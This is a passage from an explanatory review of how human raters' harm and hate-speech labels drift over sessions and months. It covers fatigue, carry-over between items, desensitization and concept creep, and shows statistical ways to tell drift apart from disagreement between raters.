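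| Explanation | Ability to tell harmful from harmless | After a break | After a mild first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Probably falls | Flagging recovers | Flagging still falls |
| Habituation | Little change | Flagging recovers at least partly | Little or no fall |
| Contrast with earlier tweets | Little change | Little change | Flagging rises |
| Learning the guidelines | Improves | No change | Flagging still falls, if the mild tweets include suitable practice |

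Response times would be less useful, because both practice and carelessness can make people faster.

### Carry-over from one item to the next

Labels can also depend on the item the rater labeled just before. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) looked for this in several datasets labeled by online workers, estimating how a worker's previous answer affected the next one after accounting for the next item's correct answer.

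Workers tended to alternate their answers in two yes/no tasks, one about whether one sentence followed from another and one about which of two events happened first. The effect was stronger in the task about events. If a worker with at least 60% accuracy has an even chance of answering "true" after a "false," the published coefficient implies a chance of about 36% after a "true."

Contrast could explain this, but so could the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect a random sequence to balance out quickly. Someone who believes about half the answers should be "true" may become suspicious after giving that answer two or three times in a row. Mathur and colleagues cite evidence of the same habit in asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires.

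When workers scored translations on a 100-point sliding scale, the effect was reversed, and a high score for one translation tended to raise the next. Among workers who passed the quality checks most convincingly, a one-standard-deviation increase in the previous score raised the next by 0.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 among workers who failed the checks.

The effect in good workers is probably larger than 0.03. The researchers had no expert scores for the translations, so they used the average of at least 15 workers as the correct answer. These workers had all scored the translations in the same order, so the average included any carry-over they shared.

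Averaging workers' scores didn't remove the bias, because the workers saw the translations in the same order. For a single worker, translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers only reduced the gap to 0.12.

To see why, suppose the previous translation raises everyone's score by 0.1, and each worker also makes a personal error of about 0.7 in either direction. The personal errors mostly cancel out, so in an average of 15 workers they shrink to about 0.18. The increase of 0.1 doesn't shrink at all, because everyone makes the same mistake. If the workers had seen different orders, the previous translation would have raised some scores and lowered others, and this would have mostly canceled out too. (Some of the remaining gap may be chance, since good translations could have happened to follow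 other good ones.)

If harm raters behave similarly, a rater who has just flagged one response may hesitate to flag the next, while a rater using a severity scale may give neighboring responses scores that are too close. A majority vote wouldn't correct either error if everyone saw the responses in the same order. Mathur and colleagues found no reliable carry-over among good workers in the task most similar to harm rating, which was rating news headlines for anger, fear and other emotions. But the workers rated six other qualities between one anger rating and the next, which may have interrupted the effect.

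Carry-over can't easily explain the decline over 50 tweets. It makes individual labels less accurate, but its average effect should level off after the first few items if the mix of items is stable.

The translation scores also provide some evidence against fatigue. If tired people relied more on their previous answer, carry-over should have grown over the 100 translations in a set. Among good workers, it fell from 0.044 in the first third of the set to 0.015 in the last. Mathur and colleagues think these workers were still learning to use the scale at first. Carry-over didn't decline among workers who had failed the checks.

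### Practice and lapses in longer sessions

Other labeling research also suggests that people improve at first. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou, 2018) reviews studies in which workers' labels became more reliable toward the end of a session. Workers also got much faster at first, then their speed leveled off.

The researchers' own data came from 44 computer science students who labeled the sentiment of tweets about a 2016 US presidential debate. The researchers compared each student's first 25 tweets with the next 25, and left out later tweets to avoid the effects of fatigue. Once students had some practice, their labels were more reliable for easy tweets than for difficult ones.

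Räbiger and colleagues judged reliability by how well a simple program trained on similar labels could predict the labels. This test is imperfect because a student who gave nearly every tweet the same label would also be very predictable. Since they left out the later tweets, their results can't show when practice stops helping and fatigue begins.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* examines longer records, from image labeling. Of the 2,571 participants, 18 (less than 1%) had their accuracy fall by more than ten percentage points over 200 images. If everyone had matched the average accuracy of about 95%, chance would have produced only about two such drops. Chance would have produced more among less accurate people, so a count of people who improved by the same amount would be a useful comparison. Half of the 18 had passed the attention checks.

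The raters' accuracy changed in very different ways. One person was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. Another fell to about 15% accuracy between the 100th and 120th images, then returned to the original level. The second person still passed nine of the ten attention checks, so a few scattered checks can easily miss a short lapse. Comparing only the first and second halves of the session might miss it too.

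The same paper describes studies of radiologists, who work much longer shifts. In one study, 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. They raised more false alarms as the morning went on, whereas the people labeling tweets flagged less over time. If fatigue caused both changes, it doesn't always make people flag less. A tired radiologist may prefer to flag a doubtful case because missing a cancer is more frightening than raising a false alarm.

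Another study compared more than 117,000 preliminary reports by trainee radiologists with the final versions that senior staff had reviewed. The two versions became less similar over the working day, except for a partial recovery around midday. This pattern is consistent with fatigue that eases after lunch, though the mix of patients may also have changed during the day.

Long sessions don't always change labels. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, one of the two raters, who saw the passages in random order, called them "annoying" at a steady rate after the first fifth of the work.

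Some researchers look for fatigue in the pattern of labels instead of their overall level. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) follows three people who labeled tweets in batches and measures how many times in a row each gave the same label. These runs averaged 1.4 to 1.5 labels in the training batch and 1.7 to 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. The trend was clear for two of the three, and agreement between the raters fell most steeply in those later batches.

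Long runs of the same label may mean a rater has stopped thinking about each tweet, but they also appear when one label becomes more common. With three equally common labels in random order, runs average 1.5 labels. If one label's share rises to 60% and the others fall to 20% each, the average becomes 1.8 even if the rater considers every tweet carefully.

### Fatigue when rating language model text

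Few studies have tested for these effects in people who rate text from language models. One of the largest, *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025), had 420 people compare pairs of answers to search queries. People wrote half of the answers, and a language model wrote the rest. A typical questionnaire had 15 pairs in random order and took about 25 minutes. Raters agreed about as much in the first half of the questionnaire (average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.19) as in the second (0.20).

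This result suggests that raters didn't become careless, but it is weak evidence about drift, because raters who all became more lenient together could still agree just as well. They were also comparing answers, so a shift in their standards would have mattered less. Agreement was also so low from the start that it had little room to fall.

Researchers can easily ask raters whether they were tired, but raters may not know how fatigue affected their ratings. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people rated stories and then answered a survey. Four reported no fatigue. Of the three who felt tired, one thought it would have changed their ratings and two said "maybe." The raters also worked at a steady pace, which fits their answers, but a rater can keep the same pace while becoming more lenient.

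The study closest to harm rating is probably Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk's *WarBias* (2026), a collection of stereotypes about veterans and people displaced by war. A language model wrote sets of three Ukrainian sentences: a stereotype, a sentence meant to counter it and an unrelated sentence about the same group. Volunteers accepted or rejected each set, mostly based on writing quality and whether the second sentence countered the first. In the second round, 34 volunteers used an app that suggested a break after every 25 sets.

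The volunteers rejected fewer sets later in their sessions. This resembles the decline in the tweet experiment, but it could have happened even if nobody's standard had changed. The app showed disputed sets first, so the later ones were probably better. Makovska and colleagues also note that the six people who did the most reviews rejected fewer sets overall. Only people with long sessions contribute to the later positions, so the average rejection rate would fall as stricter volunteers stopped work.

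The app also included sets with a deliberate mistake, such as an unrelated sentence in place of the one that should counter the stereotype. These sets are a better test of whether volunteers became less careful, because the right answer was always to reject them. The volunteers caught 80% of the mistakes, but they reviewed these sets only 109 times, too few to trace a change over a session.

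## How do labels change over weeks and months?

A change in a rater's idea of harm may last for months, whereas fatigue can pass overnight. The most direct way to detect such a change is to have raters label the same items again weeks later, but researchers seldom do this. Abercrombie and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves, and only one of those was about abusive language.

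### Labeling the same items twice

Abercrombie and colleagues also had online workers label 50 items from each of four datasets, then invited them to label the same items again two weeks later. Sixteen people finished both rounds. When they judged whether texts were offensive, they repeated their earlier answer 74% of the time. The rates were similar for the three tasks unrelated to harm, from 69% for sentiment to 80.5% for whether a word refers to anything.

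These figures probably exaggerate the problem in ordinary projects, because the researchers chose items on which earlier raters had disagreed. But Abercrombie, Dirk Hovy and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran found a very similar rate for hate speech in 2023, using workers from the same website and a comparable gap between labeling rounds.

People also seem to become less consistent as the gap between ratings grows. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two experiments on other tasks. In one, self-agreement fell steadily as the gap went from one week to a month, and in the other, ratings became less consistent as it went from minutes to days. Drift could explain this, but so could memory, because people who still remember their first answers will look more consistent than they are.

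### Noise, learning or drift?

A rater who hasn't drifted could produce a figure like 74%. The rater in the signal detection example, with a *d′* of 2 and a criterion of 1.0, flags 84% of harmful items and 16% of harmless ones. If the rater forms a fresh impression at each reading, they will give an item the same label twice 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²).

The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. Suppose the rater labels the same 1,000 items twice, and experts consider 100 of them harmful. The table shows how many items the rater would start flagging and how many they would stop flagging.

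| Change between the two rounds | Same label twice | Harmful items: newly flagged / no longer flagged | Harmless items: newly flagged / no longer flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 13 / 13 | 120 / 120 |
| Criterion falls to 0.5 | 65% | 15 / 6 | 234 / 99 |
| Impressions twice as noisy | 63% | 11 / 26 | 234 / 99 |
| Impressions half as noisy | 83% | 16 / 2 | 17 / 140 |

Steady noise produces equal numbers of switches in both directions, however rare harmful items are. A clear imbalance therefore shows that the rater has changed, but not how. In the second and third rows, the rater appears to have become stricter, and the results for harmless items are the same in both. Only the results for harmful items show that one rater has lowered the criterion and the other has become worse at telling harmful items from harmless ones.

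The rater in the last row has become better at telling harmful items from harmless ones. They raise so many fewer false alarms that a project manager without the experts' verdicts might think they had become too lenient.

The percentage of flags a rater drops can also be mistaken for a change in judgment if new flags aren't counted. The unchanged rater flags about 227 items in the first round, then drops 59% of them in the second and flags an equal number of new ones.

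Chance can also produce an imbalance when there are few switches. The usual check, McNemar's test, treats each switch as a coin toss. If all the switches go in one direction, six is the fewest that pass the conventional 5% threshold. The two switches in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, both in the same direction, give a *p* value of 0.5.

### A month of practice

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of labels before and after a long annotation job. In the study, 25 people read AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and identified the techniques used from a list of 20, such as flattery. Each person labeled 30 dialogues, spent two weeks labeling about 175 others, and then labeled the first 30 again from scratch.

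Raters changed many of their own labels between the two sets, though the project-wide figures barely changed. The average agreement between a person's own two sets of labels (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.442, and for the average technique, just 65% of the original labels remained. Alpha between raters went from 0.319 to 0.327, a difference that chance could easily explain, and the total number of technique labels went from 1,821 to 1,816.

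Some of the changes were systematic. Raters used "liking," a vague category, 25% less often the second time, and "labeling," which often replaced it, 46% more often. Psychologists and communication experts went from marking 2.06 techniques per dialogue to 2.29, while the teenagers, parents and teachers went from 2.68 to 2.51. These shifts canceled out in the total, so a project's overall rate of harmful labels can stay stable while some raters become stricter and others more lenient.

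Markiewicz and colleagues think the raters were learning. As evidence, they gave language models either the first or the second set of labels as examples and tested how well the models predicted the majority's labels on 800 of the other dialogues, leaving out 71 that had no majority label. The second set worked slightly better. With 30 examples, the models' answers overlapped with the raters' by 0.536 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.521 for the first set.

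However, the same raters had labeled those 800 dialogues in the weeks between, so the result shows that their final labels were closer to their middle labels than their first labels were. Raters who had adopted a worse concept of harm in the first few days and kept it would have produced the same pattern. The researchers also held a question-and-answer session after the first 30 dialogues, which may have caused some of the change. The raters' increased confidence isn't evidence that their labels became more accurate.

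When raters described what could happen to the teenager in the second round, they moved toward calling consequences possible rather than certain 335 times, and in the other direction 74 times. A harm rater who made the same shift might flag fewer responses because the damage seemed less certain, or more because they had thought of more ways a response could do damage.

An annotator's labels can change over time even when the annotator invented the categories. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, describes an expert who invented a scheme of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return," for labeling segments of myths. The expert segmented and labeled each of three Sumerian myths three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The expert divided the myths fairly consistently (Cohen's kappa between 0.47 and 0.73) but did not label the segments consistently (0.17 to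 0.29).

Random error doesn't fully explain the expert's changes. In two of the myths, a function began one step earlier or later than in another reading about twice as often as chance would predict. Shvets noticed this pattern before designing the test for it, and there was only one human reader, so the result needs repeating. But it suggests that someone can keep the same categories while moving the boundaries between them.

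### Three raters over ten weeks

Most projects never repeat an item, so researchers have to look for drift in other records. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, the three raters whose runs of identical labels grew longer also agreed less with each other over time. Their kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh.

Working faster doesn't seem to explain why the raters agreed less. Their typical time per tweet dropped from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but they sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was steady. Agreement fell most sharply, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth batches, after their pace had leveled off. They also spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the others.

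The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the raters had labeled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labeled it within a minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first rater from the last. Drift could cause this, since raters whose standards change independently would have had more time to diverge.

But there are other possible causes. The time between raters averaged less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the seventh, so anything else that got worse late in the project would produce the same pattern. The raters were students, for example, and the later batches ran into the end of the semester. The 0.98 is also suspiciously high for a task in which the line between "negative" and "neutral" caused 1,448 disagreements. The software hid the raters' labels from each other, but people who labeled the same tweet within a minute may have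 been sitting together and discussing it. Without repeated tweets, the data can't show whether any of the three raters changed their standard.

### Does harmful text lose its power to shock?

People who see disturbing material every day often describe desensitization, a weakening of their emotional reaction. Police staff interviewed for *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material* said their distress faded with repetition and returned mainly when they saw something new. One investigator, who had felt physically sick at first, could now "happily eat sandwiches while doing it." Two participants worried about what this meant for their sense of right and wrong.

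*When Testing AI Tests Us* describes similar reports from content moderators, who remove harmful posts from social media. They seem to develop emotional distance naturally as a way of coping. The paper compares their work with that of AI red-teamers, who also have to identify and document harmful content repeatedly.

The studies that follow moderators over time don't seem to measure whether their decisions change as their feelings do. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) compared moderators with technology support workers and assessed them again three months later. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed moderators for 18 months. Both studies measured the moderators' mental health but not their labels.

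The evidence about judgments comes mostly from members of the public. *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) combined two national surveys with an experiment on 76 people. People given "desensitization training" became less sensitive to hate speech than a control group, and more prejudiced toward its targets. (Sensitivity here means how strongly hate speech affects someone, not the *d′* of signal detection theory.) The surveys also linked frequent exposure to lower sensitivity, but they can't easily show which came first.

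Repetition can also have a lasting effect on moral judgments. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, researchers texted 607 American adults headlines about corporate misconduct, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. After 15 days, people rated the misconduct they had read about repeatedly as less unethical than misconduct that was new to them. The usual explanation is that repetition dulls anger, and people who are less angry judge less harshly.

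Harm raters rarely see the same text repeatedly. They see the same kind of text, which may have a different effect. In Langenkamp's thesis, *When Hatred Becomes Mundane*, people saw half of a set of offensive statements, then rated all of them. In the main analysis, they didn't rate the familiar statements as less offensive than the new ones. However, they rated later statements as less offensive than earlier ones, whether or not they had seen them before. If this happens to harm raters, they could become used to insults in general without seeing any insult twice. But the lower ratings could also reflect fatigue or contrast with earlier statements.

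Labels for mild content may change the most. For *Too much of what?* (2025), Meerson, Koban and Matthes surveyed Austrians twice, two months apart. According to a summary by Alina Vianne Barr, the more often people encountered vulgar or harsh language, the less they supported moderating it. Support for action against discriminatory statements and threats stayed strong even among people who saw a lot of them. A harm rater might likewise become more tolerant of rudeness while still flagging every threat. Because many borderline items are rude and few are threats, the change would appear mostly in labels for borderline items. The survey can't establish that exposure lowered support for moderation, and people who don't mind vulgar language may spend more time where it is common.

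Repetition may also make raters less likely to flag misinformation, because false claims seem more accurate to people who have seen them before. A rater who starts to believe a bogus cure works has no reason to flag it. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* found that getting moderators to think about accuracy when they first saw a claim was a partial remedy.

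### Weaker feelings and the decision to flag

Raters whose emotional reactions have dulled may still flag as much content as before, because someone who applies a rule about weapon instructions doesn't have to be upset by them. Dulled emotion should matter most when raters judge harm by their own discomfort, which they are likely to do where the guidelines are vague.

Some evidence suggests that feelings influence these judgments. *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms* cites findings that exercises designed to increase empathy make people more sensitive to hate speech again and less supportive of it. But disapproving of a statement is different from deciding that it breaks a rule.

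*Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues, 2025) measured perceived severity separately from the decision to act. In the study, 2,622 people in Germany and the United States acted as moderators and each judged eight invented social media posts. They rated the second to eighth posts as less hateful and less offensive than the first, but were more willing to delete them.

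In signal detection terms, the impressions became weaker and the criterion for acting on them fell even further. Suppose dulling lowers all of a rater's impressions by 0.3. If the criterion stayed at 1.0, the share of harmful items flagged would drop from 84% to 76%, and the share of harmless items from 16% to 10%. But if the criterion also fell to 0.5, the rater would flag 88% of harmful items and 21% of harmless ones. The rater would then be labeling more strictly than before, even though every item looks milder to them.

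A second result from Munzert and colleagues suggests why the criterion might fall. They randomly assigned people to answer questions about free speech before or after judging the eight posts. Those who judged the posts first were 8 percentage points less likely to agree that people should be able to express deeply offensive opinions in public. Acting as a moderator may make hate speech seem like a more serious problem, even as each example becomes less shocking.

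Eight posts are far fewer than a rater normally handles, and the first post is a poor baseline because people have nothing to compare it with. The urge to act may well fade over months while desensitization continues. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that a desensitized rater is a lenient one. A project could ask its raters both how severe each response is and whether to flag it, and see which answer changes.

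### New rules, new meanings and wider concepts

Labels can also change because of events outside the rater. The simplest is a revision of the guidelines, which applies to everyone from a known date, though labels may take longer to change. If raters judge partly by remembered cases, someone who has flagged hundreds of replies for swearing will still compare new replies with those after the project allows swearing. Their labels would then drift for weeks after the revision.

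The meaning of the text can change too. In 2016, many people learned that antisemites on social media were putting triple parentheses around the names of Jewish people. A rater who had passed such a post in 2015 as oddly punctuated would now have had good reason to flag it. Then many Jewish users put the parentheses around their own names in defiance, so raters had to consider who was using them. In cases like this, it is a mistake to give the same text the same label every time.

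Over longer periods, the concept of harm itself may widen. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for changes in how academic psychology used ideas such as abuse, bullying, trauma and prejudice. He argued that these concepts had spread to new kinds of cases and to milder ones. Bullying, for example, once meant repeated aggression among schoolchildren, but came to include the behavior of adults at work.

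Critics object that the word "creep" makes moral progress sound like a fault. Emotional abuse hurt people before psychologists called it abuse, and a wider concept can help victims get support. Haslam acknowledged such benefits but warned that wider concepts could lead people to see ordinary difficulties as injuries. His original evidence came mainly from psychologists' writing, so it doesn't show how far the public's concepts had moved. Prevalence-induced concept change could be one cause of the widening, if people apply words like "abuse" more widely as severe cases become rarer. However, hour-long experiments can't establish what happens over decades.

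Gradual widening of this kind would probably have little effect on a rater in a few months, but it matters more for datasets that developers use for years. Public standards can also change faster after major events, and Abercrombie and colleagues suggest the #MeToo and Black Lives Matter movements as examples. Raters might then still agree with each other but disagree with their own earlier labels.

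Public standards don't always become stricter. In *Media of Contempt*, Soral, Liu and Bilewicz (2020) surveyed Polish adults twice, six months apart. Frequent social media users saw anti-Muslim hate speech as more normal than people who got their news from traditional media. Other differences between the groups could explain this, but raters use social media too, and what they read there may affect what they consider normal at work.

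A project could help separate these outside influences from changes caused by the job by giving new recruits the same guidelines and training as the original raters and having them label old borderline items. The recruits' labels should differ from the original raters' first labels if public standards have changed, but should be similar if only the experienced raters have changed.

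## How does drift differ from disagreement between raters?

Comparing new recruits with experienced raters reveals drift only if the recruits start with the views the experienced raters once had. They may not, because people disagree about harm before they label anything. Two raters can disagree about the same crude joke for years without either of them drifting. Two others can agree on every item in January and again in June, even though both became much stricter in between. Measures of agreement would show the first pair's disagreement but not the second pair's drift.

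### The parts of a label

Suppose raters score how harmful each item is. Rater *j*'s score for item *i* at time *t* can be written as a sum:

$$y_{ijt} = h_i - l_j + s_t + r_{jt} + e_{ijt}$$

Here *h* is how harmful the item seems to an average rater at the start of the project, and *l* is the rater's lasting leniency. All raters share the trend *s*, *r* is the rater's own departure from that trend, and *e* is noise. Both *s* and *r* start at zero. With yes/no labels, the rater flags an item when the total exceeds a fixed criterion, so a rising trend has the same effect as a falling criterion.

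The table shows how a lenient rater and a strict rater score an item with an apparent harm of 5 in January and again in June. The lenient rater starts one point below average, and the strict rater starts one point above.

| Change from January to June | Lenient rater | Strict rater | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 → 4 | 6 → 6 | 2 → 2 | 5 → 5 |
| Shared trend of +1 | 4 → 5 | 6 → 7 | 2 → 2 | 5 → 6 |
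| Own trends of +1 and −1 | 4 → 5 | 6 → 5 | 2 → 0 | 5 → 5 |

In the last row, both raters have drifted, and the result is perfect agreement. A project manager could easily take this for successful training.

Drift can also look like disagreement. If all raters' scores drift up by one point between January and June, two equally lenient raters will differ by a point when one scores an item in January and the other scores it in June, even though they would have agreed if they had scored it on the same day.

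### Which parts can a project estimate?

When each item gets only one label, the scores combine the effects of the items and the raters. If scores rise, the items may have become worse or the raters stricter. Randomization can help separate these effects. If items are assigned to raters at random, differences between the raters' average scores reflect differences in leniency. If the items are also drawn in random order from a fixed pool, a change in the overall average reflects drift. This second comparison doesn't work for a project that keeps updating its model, because the pool of items keeps changing.

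When several raters score the same item at the same time, subtracting one rater's score from another's removes the item's apparent harm, but it also removes any drift the raters share. Adding more raters doesn't reveal that drift, because a hundred raters who all become stricter by the same amount produce the same scores as a hundred steady raters whose items become more harmful.

To detect a shared trend, the project has to have the same items rated at different times. If one rater scores an item twice, subtracting the first score from the second removes the item's apparent harm and the rater's leniency, leaving the rater's total drift plus noise. If several raters do this, their average change estimates the shared trend, and each rater's difference from that average estimates that rater's individual drift.

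| Labels collected | Lasting leniency | Shared trend | Rater's own trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per item | Only if raters get random items | Only with random order from a fixed pool | Only if raters get random items throughout |
| Several raters per item, all at the same time | Yes | No | Yes, relative to the other raters |
| One rater, same items twice | No | Only combined with the rater's own | Only combined with the shared trend |
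| Several raters, same items twice | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Leniency is always relative to other raters. If every rater became one point more lenient and every item one point worse, the scores would stay the same. The method also assumes that an item's meaning doesn't change between readings, which was not true of the triple parentheses.

### How much do raters differ?

Raters differ widely even after researchers remove the careless ones. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected safety ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one part of the project, 123 Americans rated the same 350 conversations, and the researchers excluded 19 of the raters for poor work.

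*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analyzes more than 100,000 ratings of these conversations and 990 others. Its simplest model has one term for each conversation, one for each rater, and noise. By a rough calculation from the published estimates, differences between conversations account for 32% of the variation on the model's underlying scale, and differences between raters account for almost as much, 28%. The remaining 40% combines noise with individual raters' reactions to particular conversations.

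Demographics explain little of this. When the researchers added race, gender, age and education to the model, the remaining differences between individuals were about as large as before. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, found similarly small group differences when 637 people from 30 demographic groups rated AI-generated images. The probability that a woman would give a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For Black raters compared with white raters, it was 0.57.

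Attitudes can predict ratings much better. In Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues' *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), 641 Americans rated 15 social media posts, five of which were anti-Black. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found those five less racist, with a correlation of −0.57, so these beliefs account for about a third of the variation in people's average ratings. Black and white raters did not differ reliably in how racist they found the posts. A second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, also linked racist beliefs to lower ratings of anti-Black posts.

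Part of the correlation may exist because rating the posts affected people's attitudes, since they answered the attitude questions afterward. Munzert and colleagues found that judging hateful posts can reduce support for offensive speech. But this effect would strengthen the correlation only if people who found the posts more offensive also changed their attitudes more.

*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar link for misogyny. Among 109 online workers, political views, personality and sexist attitudes were related to the share of tweets a person tagged as hate speech.

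These studies show that people differ, but a single round of ratings can't show that the differences last. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a rater's standard can stay fixed, at least through one long task. Three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot replies on eight qualities, using a detailed five-point rubric that they had practiced with for 90 minutes. On one of these qualities, how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of an AI system, the most lenient psychiatrist gave an average of 3.8 and the strictest gave 2.1.

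The strictest psychiatrist scored 332 of the 360 replies exactly 2, so those scores can't have drifted much. In an interview, this psychiatrist said they gave high scores only to replies that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional. The most lenient psychiatrist was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Both standards are coherent, and reading the replies more carefully wouldn't make the two psychiatrists agree.

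Krippendorff's alpha for this quality was −0.20, which means agreement was worse than chance. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as a sign that some raters systematically gave high scores where others gave low ones. But a steady difference in leniency is enough to make alpha negative. If one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2, alpha is close to −1, even though they never rank two replies in opposite orders.

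### Estimating each rater's leniency

Rasch models, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, estimate leniency by placing raters and items on the same scale. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) applies one to a ten-question survey about online comments, and Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use the same equation:

$$\ln\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta - (\alpha + \delta + \tau_k)$$

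The left side compares the probability that a rater answers *k* to a question about a comment with the probability that they give the next milder answer. On the right, *θ* is the comment's hatefulness, and *δ* is the difficulty of the question, which is higher for a question about genocide than for one about disrespect. The last term, *τ*, is the extra difficulty of reaching answer *k*.

Both papers call the rater's term, *α*, "severity," but a rater with a higher *α* needs more evidence before calling a comment hateful, so it corresponds to leniency in the earlier equation. If an average rater would answer "yes" to a yes/no question about a comment half the time, a rater with an *α* one unit above average would say "yes" 27% of the time, and one with an *α* one unit below average would say it 73% of the time.

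The equation has no term for time. If a rater moved from the first of these positions to the second halfway through a project, the model would probably estimate their leniency as about average. Statistics that measure how well each rater fits the model might reveal a problem, but not necessarily its cause. The 2020 paper used such statistics to help identify and remove raters who gave poor-quality labels. A project that did this could discard a diligent rater who had drifted, without its staff ever learning that the rater had become more lenient or more severe.

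Sachdeva and Boudol avoid this problem by estimating a separate *α* for each condition. They reversed the order of the survey questions for nine language models, and four became reliably less likely to choose the more hateful answers. A project could use the same method to compare a rater's *α* in January and June if some comments linked the two periods.

*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021) used a simpler Rasch model to estimate people's "tendency" to label posts as hate speech. 857 American adults judged 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each of eight groups, such as women, Muslims and liberals. Expert raters had disagreed about these posts, so most were presumably borderline.

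The researchers estimated a separate tendency for each of the eight groups. People applied the hate label slightly more often to posts about groups they considered more competent. Each extra point on an eight-point competence scale went with 3% more hate labels, or about 23% across the whole scale. A group's perceived warmth made no clear difference.

A rater may therefore be more lenient about some kinds of content than others. In an even sharper contrast, Sap and colleagues found that conservative raters and those who scored high on racist beliefs were less likely to see anti-Black posts as toxic but more likely to see posts in African American English as toxic. A single leniency score for such a rater could be near the average and predict neither kind of label well.

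### When a change of staff looks like drift

Suppose lenient raters flag 20% of borderline items and strict raters flag 40%. In January, the lenient raters do 80% of the work, and the project flags 24% of its borderline items. By June, many of them have left and the strict raters do 80% of the work, so the project flags 36%. Each rater's standard has stayed the same, although the increase makes it look as though the raters have become stricter.

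Staff changes can also hide real drift. Suppose strict raters do most of the work in January, and the project's overall flag rate is 36%. By June, lenient raters do most of the work, but each rater's flag rate has risen by 12 percentage points, so the overall rate is still 36%.

The expert labels in DICES suggest how much a change of raters could shift the results. Experts rated 30% of the 350 conversations unsafe when most crowd workers considered them safe, and the reverse was true of 4%. If a project switched from crowd workers' majority votes to expert labels halfway through, its unsafe rate for the same conversations would rise by 26 percentage points.

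DICES also illustrates the problem. The researchers collected ratings in three phases, and the ratings differed most between phases. But the third phase used new conversations that were more harmful by design. Its raters answered a different set of safety questions and were all American, whereas the earlier phases also included people in India. Any drift would be very hard to separate from the effects of these changes.

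The first two phases are easier to compare because both covered the same 990 conversations. Each had 96 raters, and 13 people took part in both. Ratings were slightly less likely to be "unsafe" in the second phase. The published estimate is too precise to come mainly from comparing two largely different groups, so it probably depends mostly on the 13 people who took part twice, which would make it evidence of drift. But in a more detailed model, white raters became less likely to choose "unsafe" while Black and Latino raters became more likely to, so the overall figure may reflect the habits of a few individuals.

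Comparing raters' labels with their own earlier ones helps distinguish drift from disagreement, but the comparison needs the same items, or at least the same mix of topics. A rater who is lenient about insults to politicians and strict about insults to immigrants will flag more posts when the project moves from one to the other, even if their standards haven't changed.

### Is a changed label a mistake?

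How drift differs from disagreement depends on what raters are asked to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of project. In a prescriptive project, the guidelines define one standard and raters apply it whether or not they share it. In a descriptive project, raters give their own opinions and the dataset serves as a survey.

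The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, who all labeled the same 200 tweets. The first group answered whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful, the second applied detailed guidelines, and the third received only a short definition of hate speech. Agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.20 in the first group, 0.78 in the second and 0.15 in the third. So people given only a brief definition seem to rely on their own views, even when the project asks them not to.

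Detailed instructions worked less well for the psychiatrists, who had to use five-point scales instead of answering yes or no and already had well-developed views about good care. The tweet experiment can't show whether guidelines that reduce differences between raters keep each rater's criterion steady over months.

Suppose a rater labels a joke about immigrants harmless in January and harmful in June. In a prescriptive project whose guidelines cover the joke and haven't changed, one of the labels is wrong, and someone should correct it. In a descriptive project, both labels may accurately record what the rater thought at the time, so changing the January label to match the June one could erase a real change in the rater's opinion.

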